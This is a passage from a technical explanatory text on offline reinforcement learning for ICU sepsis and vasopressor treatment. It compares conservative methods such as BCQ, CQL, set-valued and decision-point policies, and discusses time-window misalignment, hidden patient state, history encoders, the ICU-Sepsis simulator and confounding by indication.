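Some researchers accept much of the critics' case but still want to use the algorithm for narrower tasks. Intensive-care records rarely contain enough examples to identify the best of 25 treatments in every patient state, but they may contain enough to choose between two common treatments or to show that one treatment is usually followed by a poor outcome. Researchers have therefore built programs that stay close to what clinicians did, offer a choice of treatments, warn against some treatments, or give advice only when clinicians disagree.

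### Staying near recorded practice

The simplest restraint is imitation. Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the treatment a clinician gave in each state, by minimising this loss over the records:

loss = −log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to the treatment the clinician chose. The loss is 0.22 if that probability is 80%, and 2.30 if it is 10%. The loss does not depend on patient outcomes, so the network learns equally from doses that preceded recovery and doses that preceded death.

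Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) uses outcomes, but only to choose among familiar treatments. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduced it to deal with extrapolation error, the unreliable values that a network gives to treatments no similar patient received. BCQ first estimates p(a | s), the probability that clinicians would give each treatment, and then applies a threshold τ:

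π(s) = the treatment with the highest Q(s, a) among those with p(a | s) ≥ τ

Suppose clinicians give patients like the woman with pneumonia vasopressor level 2 in 55% of cases, level 3 in 40% and level 4 in 5%, and the network's estimated values for these levels are 60, 64 and 75. Ordinary Q-learning would recommend level 4, while BCQ with a threshold of 10% would recommend level 3. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) adapted BCQ to discrete actions, such as dose levels. On Atari video games, the adapted version beat earlier offline methods, which had done worse than the policy that produced the data.

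Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every treatment available but lowers the values of unfamiliar ones. In the version most suited to dose levels, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the following, averaged over the records:

α [ log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_c) ] + ½ [ Q(s, a_c) − target ]²

The first part is the penalty, and α sets its strength. The second part is the ordinary Q-learning error. The term log Σ exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when the network assigns a much higher value to some other treatment than to a_c, the one the clinician gave.

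For example, suppose the network values three doses at 10, 10 and 14, and clinicians gave the first two equally often and never gave the third. The log term is 14.04 and the average value of the clinicians' doses is 10, so the penalty is 4.04α. Training lowers the value of the third dose and raises the other two. Recorded outcomes limit how far the first two can rise, but there are no recorded outcomes for the third dose to limit how far its value falls.

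This penalty is identical to the behaviour-cloning loss for a policy that picks each treatment with probability proportional to exp Q. The coefficient α therefore sets how much weight imitation gets relative to Q-learning. When α is zero, the program is an ordinary Q-learner, and as α grows, its treatment choices approach those of the clinicians.

Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, then with high probability the program's estimate of its own policy's value will not exceed the true value. The more data there are, the smaller α needs to be. The proof covers errors from scarce data but not confounding by indication, because it assumes that the records show how treatments affect patients. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that the penalty tends to make estimates too low.

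*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* (Chun, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the three methods on 54,551 first intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. The patients had all kinds of illness, and 18% of stays included a vasopressor. The programs chose a dose level every hour and were rewarded for stable MAP, not survival. Chun scored the policies by weighted importance sampling (WIS) and fitted Q evaluation, in which a separate network predicts the return. The two scores are on different scales.

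| Policy | Average dose level | WIS | Fitted Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.76 | — | — |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.77 | Not reported | −98.0 |
| CQL | 0.76 | −0.01 | −97.7 |
| BCQ | 2.10 | −0.94 | −107.0 |

All three policies gave more vasopressor when MAP was lower. CQL's average dose level was almost the same as the clinicians', and its estimated return was only 0.3 higher than that of imitation, with overlapping confidence intervals. In this experiment, staying close to the clinicians' dosing left CQL hardly any room to improve on it.

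BCQ's average dose level was nearly three times the clinicians', even though its rule should keep it close to their practice and Chun describes its departures as conservative. Chun trained BCQ for 10,000 steps and the other two methods for 100,000, so the comparison provides little evidence about BCQ itself. Chun doesn't pick a best policy and considers the policies' behaviour at different blood pressures more informative than their scores.

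### Choosing from a clinician's likely treatments

Researchers can also set the degree of restraint after training. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, a language model trained to imitate clinicians uses a patient's measurements to assign a probability to each of the 25 treatments. The program draws eight treatments at random according to those probabilities. It discards any whose two value estimates differ widely, unless that would discard them all, and recommends the remaining treatment with the highest estimated value.

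The number of draws, N, controls how far the program can depart from clinical practice. A treatment with probability p appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With eight draws, if the language model gives the highest-valued treatment a probability of 10% and the treatment passes the filter, the program recommends it 57% of the time. If the probability is 1%, this falls to 8%, and if it is zero, the program never recommends the treatment.

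The researchers tested the policy on 500 MIMIC-III patients, with returns from −1 for death to +1 for survival. The doubly robust estimate was 0.88 for the policy and 0.67 for clinicians, a gain of 0.21 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.30). They also tested a policy that selected freely among all 25 treatments by estimated value. Under fitted Q evaluation, this policy and the restrained one both scored 0.68, but the unrestrained policy departed much more from clinicians' choices. Restraint therefore did not lower the estimated value. A small numerical network in place of the language model scored 0.71, so the gain came from selecting by value. The language model adds input and output in clinical terms that a doctor can read.

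The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and a single patient carried about two-thirds of the final weight. The doubly robust estimate also uses predicted returns, so it does not depend on two patients alone, but the records offer almost no way to check those predictions. Even a policy that only imitated clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences at each step multiply over a stay. Staying close to practice at every step therefore does not guarantee a reliable estimate for the whole stay. Among 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, where 34% died, the estimated gain was 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.17), which chance could explain.

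### Offering several acceptable treatments

A reward based on survival ignores side effects, patients' wishes and available equipment. Two doses may lead to almost the same survival while one does more harm to the fingers and toes. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, therefore had the program return a set of near-equivalent treatments and leave the choice to the clinician:

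π(s) = { a : Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) V*(s) }

V*(s) is the value of the state if clinicians always make the best choice, and ζ (zeta) is the fraction of that value they may give up. Suppose three treatments for the woman with pneumonia have values of 60, 58 and 50. If ζ is 0.05, the cut-off is 57, so her clinician can choose between the first two.

Q^π(s, a) is the value of treatment a in state s if the clinician later picks the worst option from every list. The method assumes the worst choices because small losses accumulate. A clinician who gave up 5% of the value at each of 18 steps would keep about 40% of it (0.95^18). Tang and colleagues proved that their method keeps the total loss within the limit when a patient can never return to an earlier state. Because patients with sepsis can return to earlier states, the evidence for them is experimental.

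The team used 20,940 MIMIC-III patients, 750 clustered states and a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital. They excluded any treatment that clinicians had given fewer than five times in a state. With ζ at 0.05, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| Best single treatment | 91.6 | 92.2 |
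| Set of treatments, ζ = 0.05 | 84.3 | 89.7 |

Offering a choice of treatments lowers the estimated value by 3% to 8%, but both policies still score far above the clinicians' observed return of 73.1. Random doses can also score far above clinicians on such tests, and Tang and colleagues say their main aim was to find reasonable alternatives, not the best policy. Many of the sets of treatments are reasonable because they group similar fluid volumes or vasopressor doses.

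Alarmingly, the program often rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to no treatment. The team, which included a critical care physician, suggests that these patients are so ill that their outcomes are similar either way. The program may instead misjudge one of the two options, because clinicians seldom leave such patients untreated. In either case, a list that includes both maximum doses and no treatment does not help a clinician decide what to do.

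Sicker patients also had fewer options. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment matters more for unstable patients, but the rule also contributes to the pattern. With ζ at 0.05, it allows a loss of 4 points in a state worth 80 but only 1 point in a state worth 20. If a state's value is negative, the rule excludes even the best treatment (for a value of −20, the cutoff is −19), so the program falls back on a single best action. A negative value on this reward scale means that the patient will probably die. The method therefore offers only one treatment for the patients for whom a single recommendation is least reliable.

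### Flagging treatments to avoid

A program may be able to warn that a treatment is dangerous even if it can't determine which treatment is best. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. If a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability at least λ, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, if a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to either outcome, the policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

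Nobody can observe a dead end directly, so the team trained two networks to estimate how close a patient is to one. The D-network learns from a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Its value Q_D is minus the lowest probability of death that the best later care could achieve. In a true dead end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment. The rule for avoiding dangerous treatments then becomes:

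π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

The R-network, which serves as a check on the first network, learns from a reward of +1 for survival. Its value, Q_R, is the highest achievable probability of survival. The program raises a yellow flag when Q_D falls below −0.15 and Q_R below 0.85, and a red flag when they fall below −0.25 and 0.75. It flags a state instead of a treatment by using the median value across the 25 treatments.

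A red flag therefore means that the estimated risk of death is at least about 25% even with the best later care. The team chose the thresholds that best separated patients who died from those who survived, and warns readers not to treat flagged states as exact dead ends.

The test set contained 282 MIMIC-III patients who died and 2,660 who survived.

| Time before the end of the record | Patients who died | False positives |
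|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2.7% had entered a flagged state | 0.2% |
| 24 hours | Over 12% of treatments had a red flag | 0.6% |
| Last 8 hours | 13.9% had a red flag throughout | Not given |

If every test patient had data at 48 hours, the program would flag about eight patients correctly and about five incorrectly at these rates. A low false-positive rate still produces many false alarms when most patients survive. The program also misses most deaths at 48 hours.

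Fatemi and colleagues then examined 151 patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag. Of these, 77 survived. The networks' estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag, just as doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply. The networks rated other treatments as safer, so the team suggests that the treatment given may have helped push patients towards a dead end. But clinicians also raise doses because a patient is deteriorating, which would produce the same pattern.

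Another problem is that Fatemi and colleagues used the last recorded point for each patient who died as the time of death, though it could be hours or days before biological death. The deaths included patients whose clinicians had disconnected life support or who had asked to stop treatment, a group the AI Clinician's developers tried to remove from their data. If these patients stay in the data, a program can classify a state as hopeless just because clinicians usually stopped treating people in it. If clinicians then stopped treatment because of a flag, the new records would seem to confirm it. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use the flags alone to deny treatment. They had not tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to review the treatments it advised against.

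### Advising only where clinicians differ

The program can also make no recommendation in most situations. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which clinicians had treated similar patients differently. The work developed from *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021). They used 15,653 MIMIC-III stays with at least three MAP readings below 65, whether or not the patient had sepsis. The program chose no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor, or both fluid and a vasopressor.

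1. The program learns how similar two patients are, using the formula exp(−Σ w_i² (x_i − x_i′)²). The x values are their measurements, and the weights w_i are larger for measurements that help predict the clinician's treatment. Identical patients score 1.
2. For each hour with MAP below 65, it finds all neighbours with a similarity of at least 0.95. A treatment is available if at least 20 neighbours received it.
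3. If two or more treatments are available, the hour is a decision point. Otherwise the program gives no advice.
4. It groups decision points into regions. It splits any region that patients often leave and re-enter within three hours, because such loops would let a policy seem to postpone death indefinitely.
5. It uses the Bellman equation to find the best treatment in each region.

The team reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 decision regions, learned three policies with different rewards, and compared them with current practice. Higher weighted importance sampling (WIS) scores are better.

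| Policy | WIS score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Reward for MAP | −0.44 | 771 |
| Reward for a lower probability of death | −0.48 | 785 |
| Reward for survival at 30 days | −0.30 | 705 |

An effective sample size of about 705 in 1,000 is very high for this field. It is this high because the policy is designed to give advice at few points and to recommend only treatments that clinicians often chose there. The team also capped the largest 5% of weights, which raises the effective sample size but adds some bias.

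The scores need careful interpretation. They combine blood pressure during the stay with death at the end, so the gap between −0.30 and −0.67 is not a difference in mortality. The policy trained on MAP used almost the same reward as the scoring did, yet the policy trained on survival scored higher. That should not happen if the model and the estimates are accurate.

The framework's main advantage is that clinicians can check all 19 recommendations. In region 2, patients had borderline low blood pressure but otherwise reassuring measurements. Clinicians tended to give a vasopressor, while two of the three policies advised no treatment, which Zhang and colleagues consider reasonable. In region 6, the policies advised both fluid and vasopressor for patients who had already received a lot of each and needed high levels of oxygen. Clinicians may have held back to avoid fluid building up in the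 lungs.

In regions 17 and 18, which had the most severe hypotension, two policies advised no treatment. Larger systems have made the same mistake with the sickest patients. Here a reviewer can find the mistake in a short list and reject it before anyone uses the policy. The team also read the notes of 50 patients whose clinicians disagreed with the policy, and found no reasons in them for the specific treatments.

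The framework does not choose a dose. The woman with pneumonia is already on norepinephrine, and her clinicians could not tell from the advice "vasopressor" whether to raise the dose from 0.20 or add vasopressin. Zhang and colleagues see the output as a list of questions for further study. Recommendations that passed clinical review and a prospective test could become written guidelines that clinicians follow without a computer at the bedside.

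Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, gave the idea a firmer mathematical basis. Their program considers a treatment only if it meets two conditions:

n(s, a) ≥ N and Q(s, a) ≥ V(s)

The first requires at least N examples of the treatment in that state. The second requires that patients who received it did at least as well as the average patient in the state. If no treatment qualifies, the program returns "DEFER" and the clinician decides. Sharma and colleagues proved limits on how much worse than current practice such a policy could be, a guarantee the 2022 framework lacks. A larger N tightens these limits but produces fewer recommendations. Like the proof for CQL, this one covers chance error but not error from unrecorded reasons for treatment.

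### What restraint costs

A policy that stays closer to clinicians' usual practice has less room to improve on it. Suppose that 97% of clinicians wean a certain kind of patient off norepinephrine too slowly, and that patients do better with the 3% who wean faster. Behaviour cloning copies the majority. BCQ with a 5% threshold excludes the better treatment, and CQL recommends it only if its estimated advantage outweighs the penalty. If the records included 600 such patients, only 18 would have received the faster weaning, too few for the 2022 framework to count it as an option. If every clinician weaned too slowly, even an unrestrained program could recommend faster weaning only by extrapolating beyond the records.

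Weakening CQL's penalty on uncommon actions brings back the risk of choosing harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed problem that has ten actions. Eight are very harmful, one is best, and clinicians usually choose the remaining one, which is mediocre. CQL picks the mediocre action when the penalty is strong and a harmful one when it is weak. The researchers recommend counting the examples of each treatment instead, because an uncommon treatment can still have enough for a fair estimate.

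Measures of agreement with clinicians are ambiguous in the same way. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* reports how often the policy matches the clinician, the probability it assigns to the clinician's action, and how far its action probabilities differ from the clinicians'. Low agreement on any of these measures could mean that the policy is dangerous or that it recommends better treatment.

Limiting the algorithm to treatments that clinicians commonly gave also does not remove confounding by indication, because the algorithm still ranks those treatments by their recorded outcomes. For example, the method that advised withholding treatment in regions 17 and 18 considered only common choices.

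A narrow recommendation is much easier to test than the AI Clinician, whose 18,750 combinations of state and treatment are too many for any trial to test. For example, a trial could randomise patients in one of the 19 regions between the two treatments clinicians already use there.

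## Whether the records reveal how patients respond to treatment

Every method that learns from outcomes, cautious or not, relies on an estimate of how patients change after each treatment. Researchers make this estimate from charts, either directly by counting transitions or indirectly by learning Q values. But the charts record only part of what determines a patient's response, and only at irregular times.

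### What the chart leaves out

MAP depends mainly on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the vessels resist the flow, so two patients can have a MAP of 57 for different reasons. One may have a strong heart and relaxed vessels, and the other a failing heart and vessels that are already constricted. Norepinephrine suits the first patient better, because in the second it mostly gives a weak heart more resistance to pump against. The 38 variables that Sun and Tang use don't include the heart's output or how constricted the vessels are, and none directly measures how much infection remains.

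Sun and Tang therefore treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The patient has a true state, s, that nobody sees. The chart shows an observation, o, with probability Ω(o | s). After treatment a, the true state changes to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Both functions are unknown, and the records contain only sequences of observation, treatment and next observation.

The Markov assumption can hold for the true state but fail for the observation. In an invented example, 200 patients all have a MAP of 65 on norepinephrine at 0.20 µg/kg/min. Half are recovering and were on 0.40 four hours ago, while the rest are deteriorating and were on 0.05.

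| | Recovering | Deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Clinician raises the dose | 10 | 90 |
| Stable four hours later if the dose goes up | 90% | 60% |
| Stable four hours later if it does not | 90% | 40% |

A program given only the current values pools the two groups. Of the 100 patients whose dose went up, 9 + 54 = 63 are stable four hours later. Of the 100 whose dose did not, 81 + 4 = 85 are stable. Raising the dose appears to reduce the chance of being stable by 22 percentage points, although it increases that chance by 20 points for deteriorating patients and makes no difference to the others.

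Adding the earlier dose to the state would separate the groups and correct the estimate. But if the groups differed only in mottled skin that nobody charted, no processing of the records could separate them.

### Cause and effect inside a four-hour window

Clinicians can change a norepinephrine infusion within minutes of a fall in blood pressure, and the drug acts within minutes. A four-hour window can therefore contain the fall, the dose change and the recovery.

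Suppose the woman with pneumonia has improved and is on 0.10 µg/kg/min, with an average MAP of 74 between 04:00 and 08:00. At 09:00 her MAP drops to 50. Her nurse raises the dose to 0.30 at 09:05, and her MAP rises to 68 by 09:30 and 70 by 10:00, where it stays. Her half-hourly readings from 08:00 to 11:30 are 74, 72, 50, 68, 70, 70, 70 and 70, which average 68.

| How researchers pair the data | State | Dose | Next state |
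|---|---|---|---|
| In the order of events | MAP 50 | 0.30 | MAP 68 |
| State and dose from the same window | MAP 68 | 0.30 | MAP 70 |
| State from the window before the dose | MAP 74 | 0.30 | MAP 68 |

When the state and dose come from the same time window, the state already includes the recovery that the drug produced, so the clinician appears to have given a high dose to a patient with acceptable blood pressure. When the state comes from the previous window, the high dose appears to have lowered the patient's blood pressure from 74 to 68.

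*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of such misalignment on reinforcement learning for sepsis. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) cites it as evidence that same-window pairing carries a serious risk of look-ahead bias, because the treatment has already influenced any measurement taken after it began. The recommended remedy is to take the state from the preceding window, as Sun and Tang do.

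Frost and colleagues then measured how often that remedy reverses cause and effect. They studied insulin rather than vasopressors, using 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on continuous infusions. A high glucose reading preceded an increase in insulin in 39,342 cases, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and a low reading preceded a reduction or stop in another 2,049, with a median delay of 8 minutes. If the reading and the response fall in the same window, the reading that prompted the dose change becomes part of the next state and looks like a result of the change. This happened in more than 70% of cases. The share was high even with one-hour windows and rose as the windows got longer.

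If an event is equally likely at any moment and a clinician responds L minutes later, both fall in the same W-minute window with probability 1 − L/W. For a 14-minute delay, that is 77% with one-hour windows and 94% with four-hour windows. Clinicians probably respond to a sudden fall in blood pressure at least as quickly as to a high glucose reading, so the event and the response are likely to share a window just as often with vasopressors.

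Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose, and many windows combined two or more separate decisions. For the woman with pneumonia, a four-hour average MAP of 68 would likewise hide the fall to 50.

### What misaligned records do to a policy

A study that uses only records cannot show whether such errors harm patients, because nobody is treated according to the learned policy. Frost and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes in the UVA/Padova simulator, which the FDA accepts as a substitute for animal studies of insulin-dosing systems.

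1. A program learned insulin dosing by trial and error and then played the part of the clinician. The team chose a version that reached about 70–80% of the program's best performance, to leave room for improvement.
2. This simulated clinician made decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours and produced 10 million records.
3. The team kept one copy of the records with the original timing. They converted other copies to regular steps of 10 minutes, 2 hours and 4 hours.
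4. They trained three offline methods on each copy, 50 times each: imitation, conservative Q-learning and a related cautious method, implicit Q-learning.
5. They tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients that had played no part in training.

With the original timing, both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. With four-hour steps, all three methods, including imitation, did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the policies trained on the original timing. When imitation learned from records with two-hour or four-hour steps, nearly every episode ended early because glucose had fallen below 0.6 mmol/L or risen above 33.3 mmol/L. Staying close to clinicians' recorded decisions therefore does not protect a policy from failing if the records misrepresent what the clinicians were responding to.

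The usual evaluation method, fitted Q evaluation, did not detect the damage. It was reasonably accurate on records with the original timing, but on records with two-hour or four-hour time steps it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's for policies that only matched the clinician or did worse. It used the same distorted records as the training, so it repeated the same errors.

The experiment shows that a policy's estimated value can rise while its real performance falls, but it doesn't measure how large the effect would be in sepsis. The virtual patients have only a few observable variables, and the simulated clinician acted at random times, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that both features may make their results more sensitive to the loss of information.

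Their proposed solution is to keep the real times of decisions and use a semi-Markov decision process, in which steps can have different lengths. The learning target becomes:

target = r + γ^Δt V(s′)

Here Δt is the time until the next decision, and r is the sum of the discounted rewards in between. A decision that stays in effect for three hours is then a single three-hour step. The method is rare in medicine. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had converted their data to regular steps, and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

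### Steps of one, two, four and eight hours

Shorter time steps are a simpler remedy. Lu and colleagues had already found that using one-hour instead of four-hour steps significantly changes the learned policy. Sun and Tang then compared four step lengths in a controlled study of 18,377 MIMIC-III stays, 5.9% of which ended in death. They used up to 80 hours of each stay, or 80 one-hour steps or 10 eight-hour steps.

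The team kept the patients, the vasopressor levels and the learning method (batch-constrained Q-learning) the same, and scaled the fluid levels to the step length. Policies with different step lengths would normally be tested on different data, so the team scored every policy on test records divided into steps of each of the four lengths. On records with one-hour steps, a four-hour policy repeated its treatment for four steps. On records with four-hour steps, a one-hour policy received patient data only at the start of each step, so its first treatment choice was applied for all four hours.

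Survival scored 100 and death 0, with no discounting in the evaluation, so each score can be read as the percentage of patients surviving. The clinicians' score was 94.1. Numbers in brackets are effective sample sizes, out of roughly 2,750 test stays.

| Policy's step | One-hour records | Two-hour records | Four-hour records | Eight-hour records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 93.5 (74) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (341) |
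| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 95.2 (81) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (327) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 91.4 (45) | 94.9 (162) | 92.7 (311) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 91.8 (81) | 94.4 (144) | 94.1 (306) |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best and were the most stable. Their results support this only weakly. The highest score in the table, 97.6, is for a four-hour policy, though that policy has the smallest effective sample size. On four-hour records, the one-, two- and four-hour policies have nearly the same score. Only one of the 16 confidence intervals lies entirely above the clinicians' score, by 0.03 points.

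The table shows results for policies that used a nearest-neighbour method to model the clinicians' choices. When the team used a neural network instead during training, the pattern across step lengths changed. One of the policies trained with the neural network scored 96.9, but its effective sample size was only 2.2.

Shorter time steps make evaluation harder because a policy has more chances to differ from the clinician. If the two agree 90% of the time at each step, they agree on every step in 12% of 20-step stays but in only 0.02% of 80-step stays. On the validation data, effective sample sizes reached more than 350 with eight-hour records but no more than 80 with one-hour records. Researchers therefore have to choose between following events closely and evaluating a policy with any precision.

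The study also can't show which step length is best for patients, because every score comes from records with regular steps, and evaluation on such records gave misleading results in the diabetes experiment. Sun and Tang add that their policies may have limited clinical use because the policies' treatment choices differ substantially from clinicians'.

### Giving the program a memory

Researchers have a better remedy for the confusion between recovering and deteriorating patients, which is to build the state from the patient's history. If P and Ω were known, a program could calculate the probability of every possible true state from the past observations and treatments. Since they are unknown, researchers train a network, the encoder, to compress the history into a list of numbers. A second network, the decoder, has to predict the next observation from those numbers and the next treatment:

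predicted o_t+1 = decoder(encoder(history up to t), a_t)

Training reduces the squared error of the prediction. Predicting well should require the encoder to retain the past information that matters for the future. The researchers then freeze the encoder and learn a policy from its output.

*An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Killian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared seven encoders in this way on 19,418 MIMIC-III patients. Six processed the history in sequence, and the seventh had no memory and used only a single time step. The best sequential encoders had a prediction error of about 0.465, only 3% lower than the 0.480 of the encoder without memory. Two of the sequential encoders did no better than the one without memory. Including age, sex and other background data usually helped, but using more than 64 numbers to represent the patient's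 state did not.

The encoder that led to an especially good policy was a neural controlled differential equation, although its predictions were among the worst (0.489). It treats the patient's condition as something that changes continuously:

dh = f(h) do

Here *h* is the encoded state, *do* is a change in the measurements, and *f* is a learned network. A rise in lactate, for example, shifts the state by an amount that depends on the patient's condition so far. The equation can handle measurements taken at irregular times, but Killian and colleagues grouped their data into four-hour windows, as in the AI Clinician work. Averaging the measurements within each window removes their order, and no encoder can recover it.

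In *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025) represented each stay as a graph. One node holds the patient's background, each four-hour step has its own node, and the links between steps record the treatments. They tried two graph encoders, both with access to the full history. GraphSAGE averages information from neighbouring nodes, while GATv2 learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

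The table lists the policies' estimated returns, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. All the policies were learned with batch-constrained Q-learning and evaluated with weighted importance sampling (WIS).

| Encoder | Uses earlier steps | Estimated return | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | No | 0.68 | Khakharova and colleagues |
| GATv2 graph | Yes | Just above 0.5 | Khakharova and colleagues |
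| GraphSAGE graph | Yes | 0.75 | Khakharova and colleagues |
| Differential equation | Yes | About 0.78 | Killian and colleagues |
| Differential equation, training stopped early | Yes | 0.92 | Gao |

Access to history doesn't guarantee a better policy. The two graph encoders received the same information, yet one scored above the encoder without memory and the other well below it. GATv2 was also the best of the study's three encoders at predicting the next observation. Many measurements probably change little in four hours whatever the clinician does, so a network can predict them well without learning much about the effect of treatment.

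The scores are also less impressive than they look. About 6% of the patients in the graph study died, so the clinicians' average return would be 0.88 without discounting, higher than that of any policy in the study. Discounting, if the team applied it, would lower the clinicians' figure too. WIS calculates its weights using a model of clinicians' decisions, and the team's model used only the current observation. The evaluation therefore assumed that clinicians ignore the patient's history, the assumption the new encoders were meant to remove.

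Gao attributes much of the variation between studies to unstable training. With differential equations, the error can suddenly rise for both the training patients and others because the numerical solution breaks down. In ordinary overfitting, the error rises for other patients but keeps falling for the training patients. The policy's return was 0.92 when Gao stopped training before the breakdown, and 0.0000003 when the encoder was trained for too long. A weighted average of +1s and −1s is unlikely to be so close to zero, so the second policy probably matched almost no patient's treatment.

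Small technical choices affected the result as much as the type of encoder did. Two of the three methods for stabilising training left the return at 0.92, but the third, gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, lowered it to 0.65. Gao chose the settings by their estimated return on the validation patients and reported the return on those same patients, which tends to inflate it.

The two studies of differential equations disagree about severity scores. Both tried rewarding the encoder for producing states that correlate with SOFA and two similar scores, SAPS II and OASIS:

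loss = prediction error − λ × (sum of the three correlations)

Killian and colleagues found no advantage in making the state correlate with SOFA. Gao found that it improved the policy once training was stable, and attributes the earlier result to unstable training. The improvement may also have come from information about the current dose, which the 33 measurements in Gao's data don't include. SOFA counts vasopressors as a sign of organ failure, so a state that correlates with it may regain some of that information. Putting the dose directly into the state would be a simpler way to provide it.

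### Simulated patients built from the records

If researchers can estimate the transition probabilities, they can also use them as a simulator in which programs learn by trial and error on artificial patients. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built such a simulator from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. It is a table with 17,900 rows, one for each pairing of 716 patient states with the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Each row gives the probability of every possible next state. Researchers can download the simulator without applying for access to patient data.

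Choudhary and colleagues largely followed the AI Clinician's method, with four-hour windows and survival measured at 90 days. They removed discounting, so the return is the probability of survival. They also required a treatment to appear 20 times in a state, up from 5, before trusting its estimated effects.

For rarer treatments, the simulator uses the average effect of the trusted treatments in that state:

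P(s′ | s, rare treatment) = average of P(s′ | s, a) over the trusted treatments a

Suppose a mildly ill patient has a 2% chance of dying in the next window with no vasopressor and a 4% chance with a low dose, and clinicians never gave such patients the highest dose. The simulator then assigns the highest dose a 3% risk of death, the average of the other two, although the real risk could be far higher. Choudhary and colleagues chose this rule so that algorithms could not gain from rare treatments and so that standard software, which requires every treatment to be available, would run. Both aims are sensible for a test of algorithms, but the simulator cannot show that an untried dose is harmful.

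Choosing treatments at random gives simulated patients a 78% chance of survival, and the best possible policy gives them 88%. About 81% of the real patients in the AI Clinician's version of this cohort were alive at 90 days, so random treatment in the simulator does almost as well as clinicians did in reality. This is partly because a random choice in the simulator always has the effect of some familiar treatment. The choice of dose may also matter less than expected, or the four-hour averages and missing variables may have hidden much of its effect.

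A simulator like this is useful for testing algorithms because researchers can calculate the best policy exactly from the table, then measure how close an algorithm comes to 88% and how much experience it needs. Choudhary and colleagues found the task challenging even for leading algorithms. Researchers can also generate artificial records, learn a policy from them and compare its estimated value with its true value in the simulator. DTR-Bench, another public platform, includes a simulated sepsis task alongside tasks in chemotherapy, radiotherapy and diabetes.

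Success in ICU-Sepsis is not direct evidence about real patients, because the table reproduces the faults of the records. If patients who received more vasopressor died more often because they were already deteriorating, the drug harms simulated patients. If averaging over four hours reversed the order of a cause and its effect, the simulator reverses it too. The Markov assumption also holds perfectly for simulated patients, since their next state depends only on the current row of the table. An algorithm can therefore ignore a patient's history without doing worse in the simulator, but it could make serious mistakes when treating real patients.

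Choudhary and colleagues say that nobody should use ICU-Sepsis to draw conclusions that guide medical practice. The diabetes simulator is a more credible representation of patients because it models the body, with separate values for each virtual patient's insulin sensitivity and rate of stomach emptying. A comparable simulator for septic shock would need to model the heart's output, the tone of the blood vessels and the course of the infection, but the records contain little information about these.

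## Whether differences between clinicians amount to an experiment

A program can compare two doses only if clinicians gave both to similar patients. The comparison is fair if the doses differed because one doctor had learned to start vasopressin early and another to wait, since the records then resemble a randomised trial. But if the doses differed because a doctor noticed something that nobody charted, the comparison mixes the effect of the dose with the effect of whatever the doctor noticed.

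Suppose 100 patients are mildly ill and 100 are severely ill. Clinicians give a high vasopressor dose to 20 of the mildly ill patients and 80 of the severely ill ones. The dose does not affect mortality, which is 10% among the mildly ill and 50% among the severely ill.

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 of 20 die | 8 of 80 die |
| Severe | 40 of 80 die | 10 of 20 die |
| All | 42 of 100 die | 18 of 100 die |

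A program given the severity of each case can compare patients of equal severity, and will find that the dose has no effect on mortality. Without that information, it will find 42% mortality at the high dose and 18% at the low dose. A larger database would not help, because 200,000 such patients would give the same two percentages.

### How much clinicians differ

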